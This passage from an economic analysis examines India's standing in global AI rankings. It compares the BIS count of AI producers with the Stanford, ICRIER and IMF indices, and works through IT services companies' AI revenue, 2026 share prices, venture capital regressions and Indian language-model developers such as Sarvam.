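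The tool covers much more than companies. Its November 2024 edition used 42 indicators, including articles in AI journals, private investment, AI laws and datasets for foundation models, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Stanford HAI grouped the indicators into categories such as public opinion and infrastructure, and a panel of experts set each category's weight. India ranked fourth, behind the United States, China and the UK.

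A year later India had overtaken the UK. Some of the rise may come from changes to the tool. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024*, by the tool's developers Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, reports that the 2025 release has fewer indicators. The data in that release run to 2024, a year behind the BIS figures. It was still the edition in use in August 2026, when The Hitavada's *India advances to global AIpower status* cited India's third place.

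India's third place is also a long way from first. The Hitavada's *India* (2025) gives scores of 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, which is a little over a quarter of the American score. Neither this rank nor India's seventh place in the BIS ranking shows how far ahead the United States and China are.

*State of India's Digital Economy, 2026* (Mishra, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) includes a newer index that ranks India fourth, behind the United States, China and Singapore. The United States scores 89.5, China 48.6 and India 37.1. ICRIER, an economic research institute in New Delhi, produced the report with funding from the technology investor Prosus.

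Mishra and colleagues used 15 indicators, including computing capacity, open-source models, open data, talent, AI skills in the population, the number of AI users, research, and safety and security. Only a few, such as private investment, newly funded companies and a score for commercial activity, come close to what the BIS paper measures. They attribute India's advantage mostly to its scale and skills. They find that India has the second-largest concentration of AI talent after the United States but much less long-term investment and computing capacity.

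India's large supply of skilled people helps it in this index whoever employs them, but engineers in foreign companies' Indian offices add nothing to its BIS total. This may explain much of the difference between India's two rankings.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that many of the indicators in their index measure inputs or intermediate steps, such as publications, patents and start-up funding, rather than results such as exports or productivity. They took most of the indicators from existing AI indices and describe their own index as a recombination of that evidence. India's fourth place in their index only weakly supports its third place in Stanford's, because the two partly depend on the same kinds of data.

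Other composite rankings place India far lower. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, ranked it 71st of 174 economies. Rishabh and Shreeti use the index in their analysis of where AI companies arise.

At the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva presented the IMF's index, which put India in a second tier. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was on the same panel and objected, pointing to Stanford's ranking. Mishra and colleagues largely side with the minister. They argue that the IMF index contains little specific to AI, since it counts broadband connections and internet users but not computing capacity or model development. They also find China's rank of only 30th implausible.

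Their main objection concerns population. Most of the IMF's indicators are per person, so they describe the conditions an average resident faces. Suppose India had 100 AI specialists per million people and Singapore had 2,000. Singapore would have 20 times as many per person, but India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have 140,000 specialists in total, and Singapore, with about 6 million, would have 12,000. An employer looking for a large workforce would care about the totals, while the per-person figures are more relevant to how easily an ordinary company can find a specialist.

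Mishra and colleagues give equal weight to scale and to intensity, meaning the use and quality of digital technology for the average person. This choice is reasonable for judging a country's influence, but it favors large countries and partly explains India's fourth place. The IMF's choice is reasonable for judging how ready the average worker or business is.

Population explains less of the difference between India's third place in Stanford's ranking and its seventh place in the BIS ranking, because both use national totals rather than per-person figures. India ranks lower in the BIS ranking because its large workforce, many research papers and active software developers count only if they belong to an Indian company that investors value at more than $500 million.

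## What accounts and share prices show about Indian IT services

HCL Technologies (HCLTech) earned about 6 per cent of its revenue from AI between July and September 2026, by its own definition of AI. It is one of the two Indian companies that Rishabh and Shreeti name, and its whole market value counts towards India's AI total. Company accounts give a rough idea of how much of that total comes from AI, and share prices show how quickly the total can change for other reasons.

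### Shares of revenue, capital spending and market value

In 2024, AI producers accounted for less than 6 per cent of listed companies' revenue in India and less than 5 per cent of their capital spending. Rishabh and Shreeti matched their AI producers by hand to S&P Global's data on listed companies. For each economy and year, they divided the AI producers' total revenue by the total revenue of all listed companies. They did the same for capital spending and market capitalisation.

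The calculation excludes private companies, so an unlisted Indian start-up does not affect the result. If Microsoft builds a data centre in India, the spending counts in the American figures.

The revenue share also depends on which other companies are listed. An oil refiner records the full price of its fuel as revenue, even if little of that is profit. India has several very large refiners, and their revenue lowers software companies' share of the total.

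Capital spending is a better guide to what kind of business the AI producers run. Owners of cloud platforms spend heavily on data centres, while IT services companies spend mostly on staff. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). A capital spending share below 5 per cent fits companies that mostly integrate and run their clients' systems, even though the BIS paper puts them in the infrastructure layer.

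AI producers made up less than 15 per cent of total market capitalisation in 2025 in every economy that Rishabh and Shreeti could measure, except the United States and Korea. They report that the share has been rising in China, Israel and the euro area, but do not mention a rise in India.

### What a higher price-to-earnings ratio means

A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market capitalisation divided by its annual net income. At a ratio of 20, investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. The median ratio of India's AI producers rose between 2010–16 and 2017–24, which may mean investors came to expect faster growth.

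But a ratio can also rise because profit falls. If a company worth $20 billion earns $1 billion, its ratio is 20. If its profit halves and investors think the drop is temporary, the share price may hold, which would raise the ratio to 40 even though investors are no more optimistic. Lower interest rates can also raise ratios, because they make future profits worth more today.

The median gives a small application company the same weight as a large IT services group, so India's median could rise even if investors paid no more for the large groups that make up most of the Indian companies' combined value. A higher ratio over 2017 to 2024 is also weak evidence that investors were paying for an Indian company's work in generative AI, because almost six of those eight years had passed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

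### How much of their revenue is AI

In October 2025, HCLTech became the first Indian IT services company to publish its AI revenue (Business Standard, December 2025). The revenue figure covers only what the company calls Advanced AI. HCLTech (2025) told investors on a call that this includes agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), physical AI such as robotics, AI engineering, and "AI Factory", its name for building large AI computing facilities. It excludes older kinds of AI, data and analytics services, and services that staff deliver with the help of generative or agentic AI.

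If HCLTech's programmers build an AI agent for a retailer's staff to use, the income counts as Advanced AI revenue. Income from updating the retailer's payroll system does not count, even if the programmers use an AI assistant to do the work, because the retailer has bought an ordinary payroll update.

Some of HCLTech's work is close to the layer where the BIS paper places the company. In July 2026, HCLTech announced that a large technology company had added more than $180 million to an AI Factory programme to build AI data centres, but HCLTech is only a contractor on such a project.

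The table shows what four large companies disclosed for July to September 2026. Rishabh and Shreeti do not name TCS or Infosys, so the table includes those two companies only for comparison.

| Company | AI revenue disclosed | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | $3.1 billion annualised, or about $775 million in the quarter | Just over 10% |
| Infosys | Given only as a share | 10.5% |
| HCLTech | $219 million in the quarter (Advanced AI only) | About 6% |
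| Wipro | No comparable figure | Unknown |

TCS's AI revenue was about three and a half times HCLTech's over the same three months. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) makes it look 14 times as large, because it puts TCS's annualised $3.1 billion (one quarter's revenue multiplied by four) next to HCLTech's $219 million for a single quarter.

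EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that the definitions also differ. TCS (2026) reported "AI Services Revenue" in January and had shortened the label to "AI Revenue" by April. Neither label shows whether the total includes data work or ordinary projects done with AI tools, both of which HCLTech leaves out. A broader definition could explain much of the gap between 6 and 10 per cent.

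AI's share of sales was lower in 2025, the year of the BIS valuations. At HCLTech, it was about 3 per cent in July to September. In December, TCS put its AI revenue at $1.5 billion a year, about 5 per cent of its sales.

If investors valued AI revenue and other revenue equally, AI would account for about $6 of every $100 that HCLTech now adds to India's total. If they paid three times as much per dollar of AI revenue, a generous assumption, AI would account for about $16, and most of the company's value would still come from other work.

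AI producers' share of listed companies' revenue in India is low, and it is even lower if only their revenue from AI is counted. If AI brought in a tenth of their revenue, as it does at TCS now, it would make up less than 0.6 per cent of all listed companies' revenue.

IMA India's *Renting Intelligence* (2026), a research paper for business executives, cites estimates from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. India has about 17 per cent of the world market for IT services but captures only about 1 per cent of the value in areas such as AI, semiconductors and very large data centres. India does much better in the BIS ranking, which counts IT services companies as AI producers rather than treating IT services and AI as separate industries.

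### AI revenue is growing, but the rest is not keeping up

Infosys's AI revenue rose from 8.2 per cent of the total in April to June to 10.5 per cent in the next quarter, chief executive Salil Parekh told investors (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). AI revenue grew by 29 per cent in three months while total revenue grew by only 1.2 per cent, so the rest of the business must have shrunk. If total revenue was 100 in the earlier quarter, AI revenue rose from 8.2 to 10.6 and all other revenue fell from 91.8 to 90.6.

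The same subtraction gives a similar result for TCS but not for HCLTech. The figures in the last column are approximate.

| Company and quarters compared | Total revenue | AI revenue | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys, April–June to July–September 2026 | +1.2% | +29% | −1.3% |
| TCS, January–March to July–September 2026 | +0.3% | +35% | −2.5% |
| HCLTech, April–June to July–September 2026 | +2.3% | +28% | +1% |

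AI may be replacing older work at Infosys and TCS, but relabelling existing work as AI could produce the same pattern. If a bank renews a $20 million maintenance contract and asks for an AI agent as part of it, the IT company might count the whole contract as AI. Its AI revenue would then rise by $20 million and its other revenue would fall by $20 million, although the bank pays no more than before. HCLTech's narrower definition allows less relabelling, so its 28 per cent growth is somewhat better evidence of new business.

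### Share prices in 2026

Shares in large Indian IT companies fell for most of 2026. On 8 June, the Nifty IT index, which tracks these companies, stood at 28,712, down 24 per cent since the start of the year (Business Today, *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers*, 2026). By 1 July, IT shares were heading for their worst year in 18 years (Business Today, *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years*, 2026). The index fell another 3.24 per cent on 9 September.

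TCS closed at 2,075.25 rupees on 8 October, down 35.7 per cent since the start of the year. That same day, it reported a quarterly profit 7.6 per cent higher than a year earlier (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*). Investors were paying much less for each rupee of profit, even as the company's AI revenue grew quickly. For TCS, at least, the rise in price-to-earnings ratios that the BIS paper found up to 2024 had reversed.

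Then the index rose by 18.06 per cent in October. In the same month, the Nifty AI Catalysts index of Indian companies linked to AI fell by 3.79 per cent and the American Nasdaq Composite by 5.3 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). On 1 December, Nifty IT fell by more than 1 per cent while AI shares elsewhere recovered, according to Moneycontrol's *IT Stock* (2026). One month and one day are too little to establish a pattern, but they suggest that investors do not simply treat Indian IT services as another AI investment. Some may buy these shares when they become less confident in AI.

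### Replacement, weak spending or new demand

The most common explanation for the fall is that AI will replace work that foreign companies now outsource to India. IT services companies have traditionally charged for their engineers' time, so a client whose project needs fewer hours can ask for a lower price. HCLTech expects AI to make developers 30 to 40 per cent more productive on a project for a European retailer, which would reduce the hours needed for the same work by 23 to 29 per cent. HCLTech would then earn less unless it charged more per hour or found more work.

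Company statements provide direct evidence of such discounts. In October 2025, HCLTech told investors that five of its ten largest renewals had increased in annual value, while parts of the others had shrunk because of AI-related productivity. These clients stayed, so a loss of customers does not explain the smaller contracts. A year later, Venu Lambu, chief executive of the Indian IT company LTM, said prices for large traditional deals were becoming "a bit unmanageable".

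Weak spending by clients is also a plausible cause, and it began earlier. According to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*, TCS's revenue was already shrinking in late 2024, after adjusting for exchange rates. It fell by 2.4 per cent over the year to March 2026. Clients who are unsure about the economy postpone projects, whether or not AI could do the work. In October 2026, Infosys lowered its growth forecast for the year to 1–2 per cent, and Wipro forecast between a 1.5 per cent fall and a 0.5 per cent rise for the following quarter.

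Market news often mixes the two causes. On 19 June, Indian IT shares dropped after Accenture, a much larger competitor, cut its forecast. RTTNews' headline, *Indian Shares Decline As IT Stocks Slump On AI-led Disruption Worries*, attributed the drop to worries about AI, but Accenture's lower forecast could equally mean that clients were spending less. Doubts about talks between the United States and Iran were also pulling down the wider Indian market that day.

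Demand for AI integration has the opposite effect. Companies that buy AI models still need someone to connect the models to old databases, test them and keep them running, and HCLTech's record $3.3 billion of new contracts in July to September suggests that many are hiring outside help. IT companies told Business Standard that smaller, shorter AI projects have better profit margins than large traditional contracts. By November the broker Kotak Neo expected the pressure on prices from AI to ease, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

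Staff numbers are inconclusive. From June to September, they rose by more than 4,000 each at TCS and Infosys and by 6,450 at HCLTech, but fell by 6,716 at Wipro. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warned in Business Standard against treating the hiring as a recovery, because graduates usually join at that time of year. He saw no material evidence yet that AI had changed how these companies operate.

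AI is probably both replacing some IT services work and creating new demand, since HCLTech reported smaller renewals and growing AI revenue in the same quarter. It is much less clear how much of the slow growth is due to AI and how much to cautious clients. TCS's share price fell while its profit was rising, so the fall mainly reflects investors' fears about later years.

### How India's AI valuation can fall without any change in AI

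Suppose India's AI producers are worth 100 in total, including 90 for IT services companies, and the UK's are worth 80. IT services shares then fall by 24 per cent, as the Nifty IT index had by 8 June, and later rise by 18 per cent, as it did in October, while all other prices stay the same.

| | Indian IT services | Other Indian AI producers | India's total | UK's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
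| After a 24% fall | 68.4 | 10 | 78.4 | 80 |
| After an 18% rise | 80.7 | 10 | 90.7 | 80 |

India drops below the UK and then overtakes it again, though its companies could have the same engineers, clients and AI products throughout. The fall reduces India's AI valuation by 21.6, more than twice the value of all its other AI producers.

Exchange rates add to the effect because an international comparison needs a common currency. In April to June 2026, TCS's revenue was 13.9 per cent higher than a year earlier in rupees but 2.7 per cent higher in dollars, according to TCS's *Transcript of the Q1 2026-27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). A dollar therefore cost about 11 per cent more in rupees than a year before. If the rupee lost 5 per cent of its dollar value in the example, India's total after the fall would be about 74.5 instead of 78.4.

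## Venture capital, investment deals and where AI companies arise

Rishabh and Shreeti found that economies that receive more venture capital (VC), or equity investment in young, risky companies, tend to have more AI producers than others of similar size. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. India receives few VC deals for the size of its economy and spends little on research, which may help explain why it has 22 AI producers while the UK has 40. The finding explains less about India's seventh place by value, because large IT services companies finance themselves from profits and the stock market.

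### Whether an economy has AI producers, and how many

Rishabh and Shreeti started with 76 economies that had a GDP above $50 billion, counting the euro area as one. Missing data reduced the number to 68 in their preferred regressions.

The first regression estimates the probability that an economy has at least one AI producer. Larger economies and those with more VC were more likely to have one, although the evidence for VC was fairly weak. Spending on research and development (R&D) made no clear difference once the regression included VC.

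The second regression estimates how many AI producers an economy has. It uses a Poisson model, which suits counts and copes with the many economies that have none:

expected number = exp(c + 1.282 × ln GDP + 0.343 × R&D + 0.018 × VC)

Here c is a constant, GDP is in current US dollars, and R&D is research and development spending as a percentage of GDP. VC is a score between 0 and 100 from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It reflects the number of venture capital deals relative to GDP, not the money invested.

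The table translates the three estimates. Each row compares two economies that differ only in the factor named.

| Difference between the economies | Calculation | Expected number of AI producers |
|---|---|---|
| GDP is twice as large | 2^1.282 | About 2.4 times as many |
| R&D spending is higher by 1% of GDP | e^0.343 | About 41% more |
| VC score is 10 points higher | e^0.18 | About 20% more |

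The margins of error are wide. For a VC score ten points higher, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no difference to about 43 per cent more companies. The United States and China have about three-quarters of the companies and probably influence the estimates strongly, but Rishabh and Shreeti report no estimates that exclude them.

VC is also hard to separate from R&D, because economies with a lot of one often have a lot of the other. WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) ranks Israel first in the world on both. A VC score ten points higher is associated with about 20 per cent more AI producers when the regression includes R&D, and about 35 per cent more when it does not.

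### Venture capital and bank loans

Rishabh and Shreeti then replaced R&D with two other sources of finance, bank credit and the stock market, each measured relative to GDP. Across the 64 economies in these regressions, a VC score ten points higher is associated with about 39 per cent more AI producers, while bank credit higher by 10 per cent of GDP is associated with only about 5 per cent more. Neither bank credit nor the size of the stock market has a clear link with whether an economy has any AI producers.

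The 39 and 5 per cent figures are hard to compare because the first is measured per point on WIPO's scale and the second per percentage point of GDP. If two economies differed by 20 points in VC score and by 150 percentage points of GDP in bank credit, the bank credit difference would carry slightly more weight in the estimates. The evidence for VC is still stronger, because its estimate is almost four times its standard error, while the estimate for bank credit is less than twice its standard error.

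According to the authors, banks want collateral and predictable income, which many young AI companies lack. A start-up in Bengaluru with eight engineers, rented computers and no profit has no building to pledge and no steady cash flow for repayments. Even if it does very well, a bank that lends to it earns only interest. A venture capital fund owns part of the company, so one large success can cover the losses from many failures.

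Rishabh and Shreeti make a partial exception for compute and infrastructure, where companies own more physical assets. The explanation also fits Indian IT services companies badly, because they are old and profitable, even though they own comparatively little equipment. Wipro, for example, began in 1945 as a maker of vegetable oil.

### Whether capital creates companies or follows them

The regressions compare economies rather than following each one over time, so they cannot show whether venture capital causes more AI companies to form. Venture capital may allow founders to start companies they could not otherwise afford. Promising companies may instead attract investors, including foreign ones, who would have ignored the country before. Good engineering universities or reliable courts could also encourage both investment and new companies. To separate these explanations, economists could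 look for a tax change that increased venture capital in some economies for reasons unrelated to AI, and compare the number of AI companies before and after the change.

The $500 million floor creates part of the correlation by itself. Suppose two countries each have ten equally good private AI companies. In one country, venture capital funds buy stakes at prices that value each company at $600 million. In the other, the companies fund their growth from profits and sell no shares to outsiders, so no investor has valued them. The first country would probably have ten AI producers in the BIS data and the second none.

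WIPO's venture capital figures come from PitchBook, as a chart in WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound* shows, and Rishabh and Shreeti also took their companies from PitchBook. If PitchBook covers a country poorly, both the country's VC score and its number of AI producers will be too low, and the two will seem more closely related than they are.

VC can still be important for AI companies, since few start-ups could pay for large amounts of computing from their own sales. But the regression does not show that India would have 20 per cent more AI producers if it raised its VC score by ten points.

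### What India's own figures suggest

Canada is a useful comparison because it also has 22 AI producers. The figures below come from WIPO's *India ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) and its equivalent for Canada, except for the company counts and GDP at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts GDP for differences in prices between countries.

| | India | Canada |
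|---|---|---|
| AI producers | 22 | 22 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | About $4 trillion | About $2.2 trillion |
| GDP at PPP | $16.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| R&D spending, share of GDP | 0.65% (2020) | 1.8% |
| VC deals per billion dollars of GDP at PPP | 0.1 (45th) | 0.4 (16th) |
| Late-stage VC deals, share of world total | 1.4% (4th) | 0.9% (8th) |

Based on size alone, the regression predicts that India would have about 2.1 times as many AI producers as Canada. Canada's higher R&D spending alone would give it about 1.5 times as many as India. Combined, these differences give India about 1.4 times as many, but a VC score 20 points higher in Canada would cancel out that lead. A gap of that size is plausible, since Canada ranks 16th and India 45th, and it would make India's 22 companies about what the regression predicts relative to Canada.

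R&D and venture capital can greatly outweigh the size of a country's economy. Israel's economy is about a seventh as large as India's, so by size alone it would have about two AI producers to India's 22, but it has 42.

India's low VC score is partly due to how WIPO calculates it. The regression uses market exchange rates to measure the size of economies, but the VC score divides deals by GDP at PPP, which is about four times as large for India. WIPO's figures imply roughly 1,600 deals in India and 1,000 in Canada. The Indian figure could be anywhere from 800 to 2,400 because it comes from a ratio rounded to 0.1. India may therefore have more deals than Canada despite its much lower rank.

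The figure for late-stage deals is probably more relevant to companies worth more than $500 million, since most private companies need several rounds of funding to reach that value. India ranks fourth in the world by this measure, so a general shortage of late-stage investors does not obviously explain its low count. But these deals cover all industries, and Indian investors may have preferred delivery, shopping and payment companies to AI.

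The regression may also predict India's count correctly for the wrong reasons. The 22 include at least two old IT services companies that did not depend on recent venture capital. If there are several more such companies, India has fewer AI producers of the kind that venture capital usually finances than Canada does, and the count does not show the difference.

### Which economies have AI companies in several layers

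Rishabh and Shreeti found that value is spread more evenly across the layers, as measured by the diversification index, in economies with more VC and in those with better scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. They also linked the index to manufacturing and university–business collaboration.

They argue that venture capital matters because the layers need different amounts of capital and carry different risks. A company that trains models may need hundreds of millions of dollars before it has many customers, while a small application company can rent a model and start selling within months. An economy with many kinds of venture investors can finance both.

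India's low diversification broadly fits its ranks of 45th in VC deals relative to GDP, 71st in AI preparedness and 91st in collaboration between universities and industry. The collaboration score comes from a survey of business executives. WIPO ranks India 35th on a more direct measure, the share of research publications that public institutions co-write with companies. So it is not clear that weak links with universities keep India's AI companies in one layer.

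Individual economies can differ greatly from the pattern. Israel ranks first in both university–industry collaboration and VC, and Canada ranks sixth in collaboration, yet most of the AI value in both countries is in applications. Rishabh and Shreeti tested each factor separately, so they cannot tell whether VC still matters after accounting for universities.

### Indian AI producers invest mostly abroad

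AI producers also invest in other companies or buy them. Rishabh and Shreeti analysed such deals from 2010 to 2025 and found that American AI producers made 64 per cent of their deals with companies in the United States, while Chinese producers made 74 per cent of theirs in China. They call this tendency to invest in companies from the same country "home bias" and treat it as significant above 30 per cent. India, Canada and Sweden were the only economies below that level.

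The paper's abstract wrongly attributes strong home bias to "all economies", although its section on deals lists these three exceptions. In their summary on the BIS website, Rishabh and Shreeti more accurately write "most economies".

A fixed threshold of 30 per cent is also not adjusted for how many companies each country has to invest in. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had 1,953 (56 per cent) of the 3,499 AI companies that received their first recorded funding in 2025, so an investor who chose among them at random would make more than half of its deals there. China had under 5 per cent of these companies, so the 74 per cent of deals that Chinese AI producers made at home reflects a far stronger domestic preference than the American figure of 64 per cent. India had about 3 per cent. If Indian AI producers made 15 per cent of their deals at home, they would still be choosing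 Indian companies about five times as often as they would at random.

India's result therefore shows that its AI producers make most of their deals abroad, not that they avoid Indian companies. AI producers in every economy except China invest heavily in the United States. Indian IT services companies have another reason to do so, because many of their clients are there and buying a US company can bring customers and specialised staff.

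Indian AI producers also invest across layers. In every economy except India, Japan and the United States, most deals are in the investor's own layer. Such deals make up over 90 per cent of the total in Sweden and between 70 and 80 per cent in Canada and China. Rishabh and Shreeti suggest that companies stay in their own layer because they know it better, even though a deal in another layer could give them abilities they lack.

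India's wider range may come from how IT services are classified. In every economy, at least 44 per cent of deals are in application companies. If an Indian IT services company buys an American business that sells AI software to insurers, the deal crosses layers because the buyer is in cloud and related infrastructure and the target is in applications. If IT services companies were in the applications layer, the same purchase would stay within one layer, and enough such deals could move India into the majority group.

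These percentages give every deal the same weight, whether it is a $2 million stake or a $1 billion takeover. They also leave out deals by venture capital funds, banks and wealthy families, so they do not show where most Indian money for AI goes.

### How much private money Indian AI companies receive

Private investment in Indian AI companies rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) gives both figures while reporting on a World Bank report on India's economy. The 2025 figure matches the $4.09 billion in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from the company Quid. The 2024 figure probably comes from the previous year's edition. Business Today's *Can India's AI dream survive a 90x funding cap with the US?* (2026) compares it with $109.1 billion for the United States, which is close to the $110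 billion that the 2026 edition implies for 2024.

In October 2026, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) gave much larger figures. They match Stanford HAI's totals for the 13 years from 2013 to 2025, which are $15.39 billion for India and $757.27 billion for the US. These totals count what AI companies in each country received, whoever the investors were, so the headline wrongly describes the $15 billion as money India invested.

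| Period | India | United States | US amount divided by India's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | $109.1 billion | 91 |
| 2025 | $4.09 billion | $285.88 billion | 70 |
| 2013–25 | $15.39 billion | $757.27 billion | 49 |

The investment gap between American and Indian AI companies narrowed in 2025, but it was still wider than in the 13-year total. In the years before 2025, American AI companies had received about 42 times as much as Indian ones. Part of the gap is due to the size of the two economies. Relative to GDP, the United States received roughly nine times as much private AI investment as India in 2025.

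India ranked sixth by private AI investment in 2025, just behind Canada and France, and fourth by newly funded AI companies, with 108. Over the whole period, it ranked eighth by investment and seventh by newly funded companies, with 542. India therefore has many new AI companies relative to the investment they receive, which is consistent with its low number of AI producers above $500 million.

Stanford HAI's figures include venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude public programmes such as the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). They also exclude the data centres that foreign technology companies are building. IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) covers those companies' commitments, which are for AI and cloud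 infrastructure over several years, not for investment in Indian AI companies.

### Why another database finds much less

Tracxn, an Indian company that tracks start-ups, has far lower totals. It found that Indian AI companies raised $822 million in equity in the first nine months of 2025, according to IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026). To reach Stanford HAI's $4.09 billion for the year, they would have had to raise about $3.3 billion in the last three months, four times as much as in the previous nine.

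Different definitions of an AI company are a more likely explanation. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, used Tracxn's "Native AI" category to find more than 2,100 Indian AI firms. By September 2025 they had raised about $4.3 billion in total, not much more than Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 alone. Quid may include companies that use AI heavily but mainly sell something else, such as loans or deliveries. One large funding round for such a company could add several hundred million dollars to Quid's total but not to Tracxn's.

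Both sources show growth, but Tracxn's figures show that few companies benefit from it. In the first nine months of 2026, Indian AI companies raised a record $1.6 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier. The number of funding rounds fell from 149 to 87, and the number of companies raising money for the first time fell from 60 to 24. The ten largest rounds accounted for 90 per cent of the money. The other 77 raised about $160 million, an average of roughly $2 million each.

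Such concentrated funding makes the regional figures unstable. In the data up to September 2025, Karnataka, which includes Bengaluru, had received 51 per cent of all AI funding. A year later, Mumbai had 48 per cent of the year's total, up from 2 per cent in the same months of 2025. A few large rounds can cause such a change even if the engineers and companies stay where they are.

Tracxn also counted fewer international investors in Indian AI companies, with 29 in the first nine months of 2026, down 38 per cent. Wealthy Indians increased their AI investments by nearly 50 per cent in 2026 to around $760 million, according to Business Today's *Indian billionaire family offices ramp up AI bets as funding rises 50%* (2026). Some of that money goes to companies overseas, so the full amount cannot be added to the Indian total.

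The same concentration could raise India's place in the BIS count quite quickly. The ten largest rounds of 2026 averaged about $150 million. If investors received a fifth of a company for that amount, the company would be worth $750 million, well above the floor. Five new companies of this kind would raise India's count from 22 to 27, past Japan's 26 in 2025. On the same terms, a typical smaller round of $2 million would value a company at $10 million, so start-ups of that size would not add to the count.

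## Tests, prices and valuations of Indian AI models

Sarvam, a developer of language models in Bengaluru, raised about $309 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.51 billion. That is three times the BIS paper's $500 million floor, so a new count would probably include at least one Indian company whose main business is AI models. Other Indian companies and a university consortium have trained models. Most of these developers would still not count in the AI models layer, because they are worth too little, belong to companies in other layers or have no shareholders.

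### Who trains models in India

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, invited proposals for models in January 2025 and had received 506 by April. It first chose four developers, Sarvam, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, and added eight more in September. The later group includes BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, and companies working on medical reasoning, engineering and brain signals. Jain and Thakur, who work in the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, list all 12 in a white paper.

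Their planned models range from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A planned size is a weak guide to the size of the finished model. Soket AI, for example, plans a model with 120 billion parameters but has so far released one with 26 billion.

The table lists one or two models from each of five developers. Krutrim and Chariot are not among the 12. A developer that trains from scratch does not start from another company's finished model.

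| Developer | Model | Parameters | From scratch | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | 106 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Sarvam | Sarvam M (older) | 23.6 billion | No, built on Mistral Small | Yes |
| Soket AI | EKA-1 | 26 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Chariot | Chariot-1 | 11 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Krutrim | Krutrim-1 | 7 billion | Yes | Yes |
| BharatGen | Param-1 | 2.9 billion | Yes | Yes |

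Sarvam built the models in its two rows differently. It adapted Sarvam M from a model by the French company Mistral, but did all the training for Sarvam-105B and a smaller model, Sarvam-30B, itself, in India, on computers it used through the IndiaAI Mission. The larger model was trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the smaller on 16 trillion, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Sarvam-105B uses about 10 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests.

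Training a model from scratch gives a developer control over the data and experience with every step, but it does not by itself make the model better. A company that adapts a strong foreign model may end up with a more capable product for less money.

BharatGen has released several small models, including Param-1 for text and others for speech recognition, speech generation and reading Indian documents. BharatGen is a consortium of universities and has no share price, so it would add nothing to India's AI valuation even if half of the country's clinics used its models.

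Some other models belong to companies that Rishabh and Shreeti would probably put in a different layer. Tech Mahindra, an IT services company like Wipro, is developing an 8-billion-parameter model focused on Hindi and its dialects. Zoho, which sells business software, has built models with up to 7 billion parameters for its own products. These models would then not appear under AI models, however good they were.

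### Sarvam and Krutrim against the $500 million floor

HCLTech led the $234 million first part of Sarvam's 2026 round, and Nvidia then added $75 million. In August, Dhruvaraj (2026) reported the $1.51 billion valuation in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* A Bloomberg story that Business Standard ran in November as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) dates a $1.5 billion valuation to April. Either way, the round came after the BIS paper's 2025 figures.

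Sarvam had raised only about $40 million before this round. If it had been worth $500 million, investors would have received less than a tenth of the company for that money, which is unusual for a young start-up. Sarvam was therefore probably missing from the BIS count of 22 AI producers.

Krutrim, started by Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the taxi company Ola, is a harder case. Investors valued it at $1 billion in January 2024, making it the first Indian AI start-up to reach that level (Madgula, 2026). *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* gives no newer valuation, and the company has changed a good deal since. It now rents out GPUs through Krutrim Cloud and offers an assistant that can order dinner or book a cab. If PitchBook still showed the 2024 valuation, Krutrim would have passed the valuation floor in 2025. But GPT-5 Pro could easily have classified it as cloud and related infrastructure,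 depending on how PitchBook described it.

"Negligible" in the 2025 data could therefore mean that the AI models layer had no Indian companies, or one or two small ones. In 2026 India's presence in that layer is better described as small. Sarvam is worth 2 per cent as much as TCS, which has about 3.6 billion shares and was worth roughly $75 billion at its closing price on 8 October. TCS may or may not be on the BIS list.

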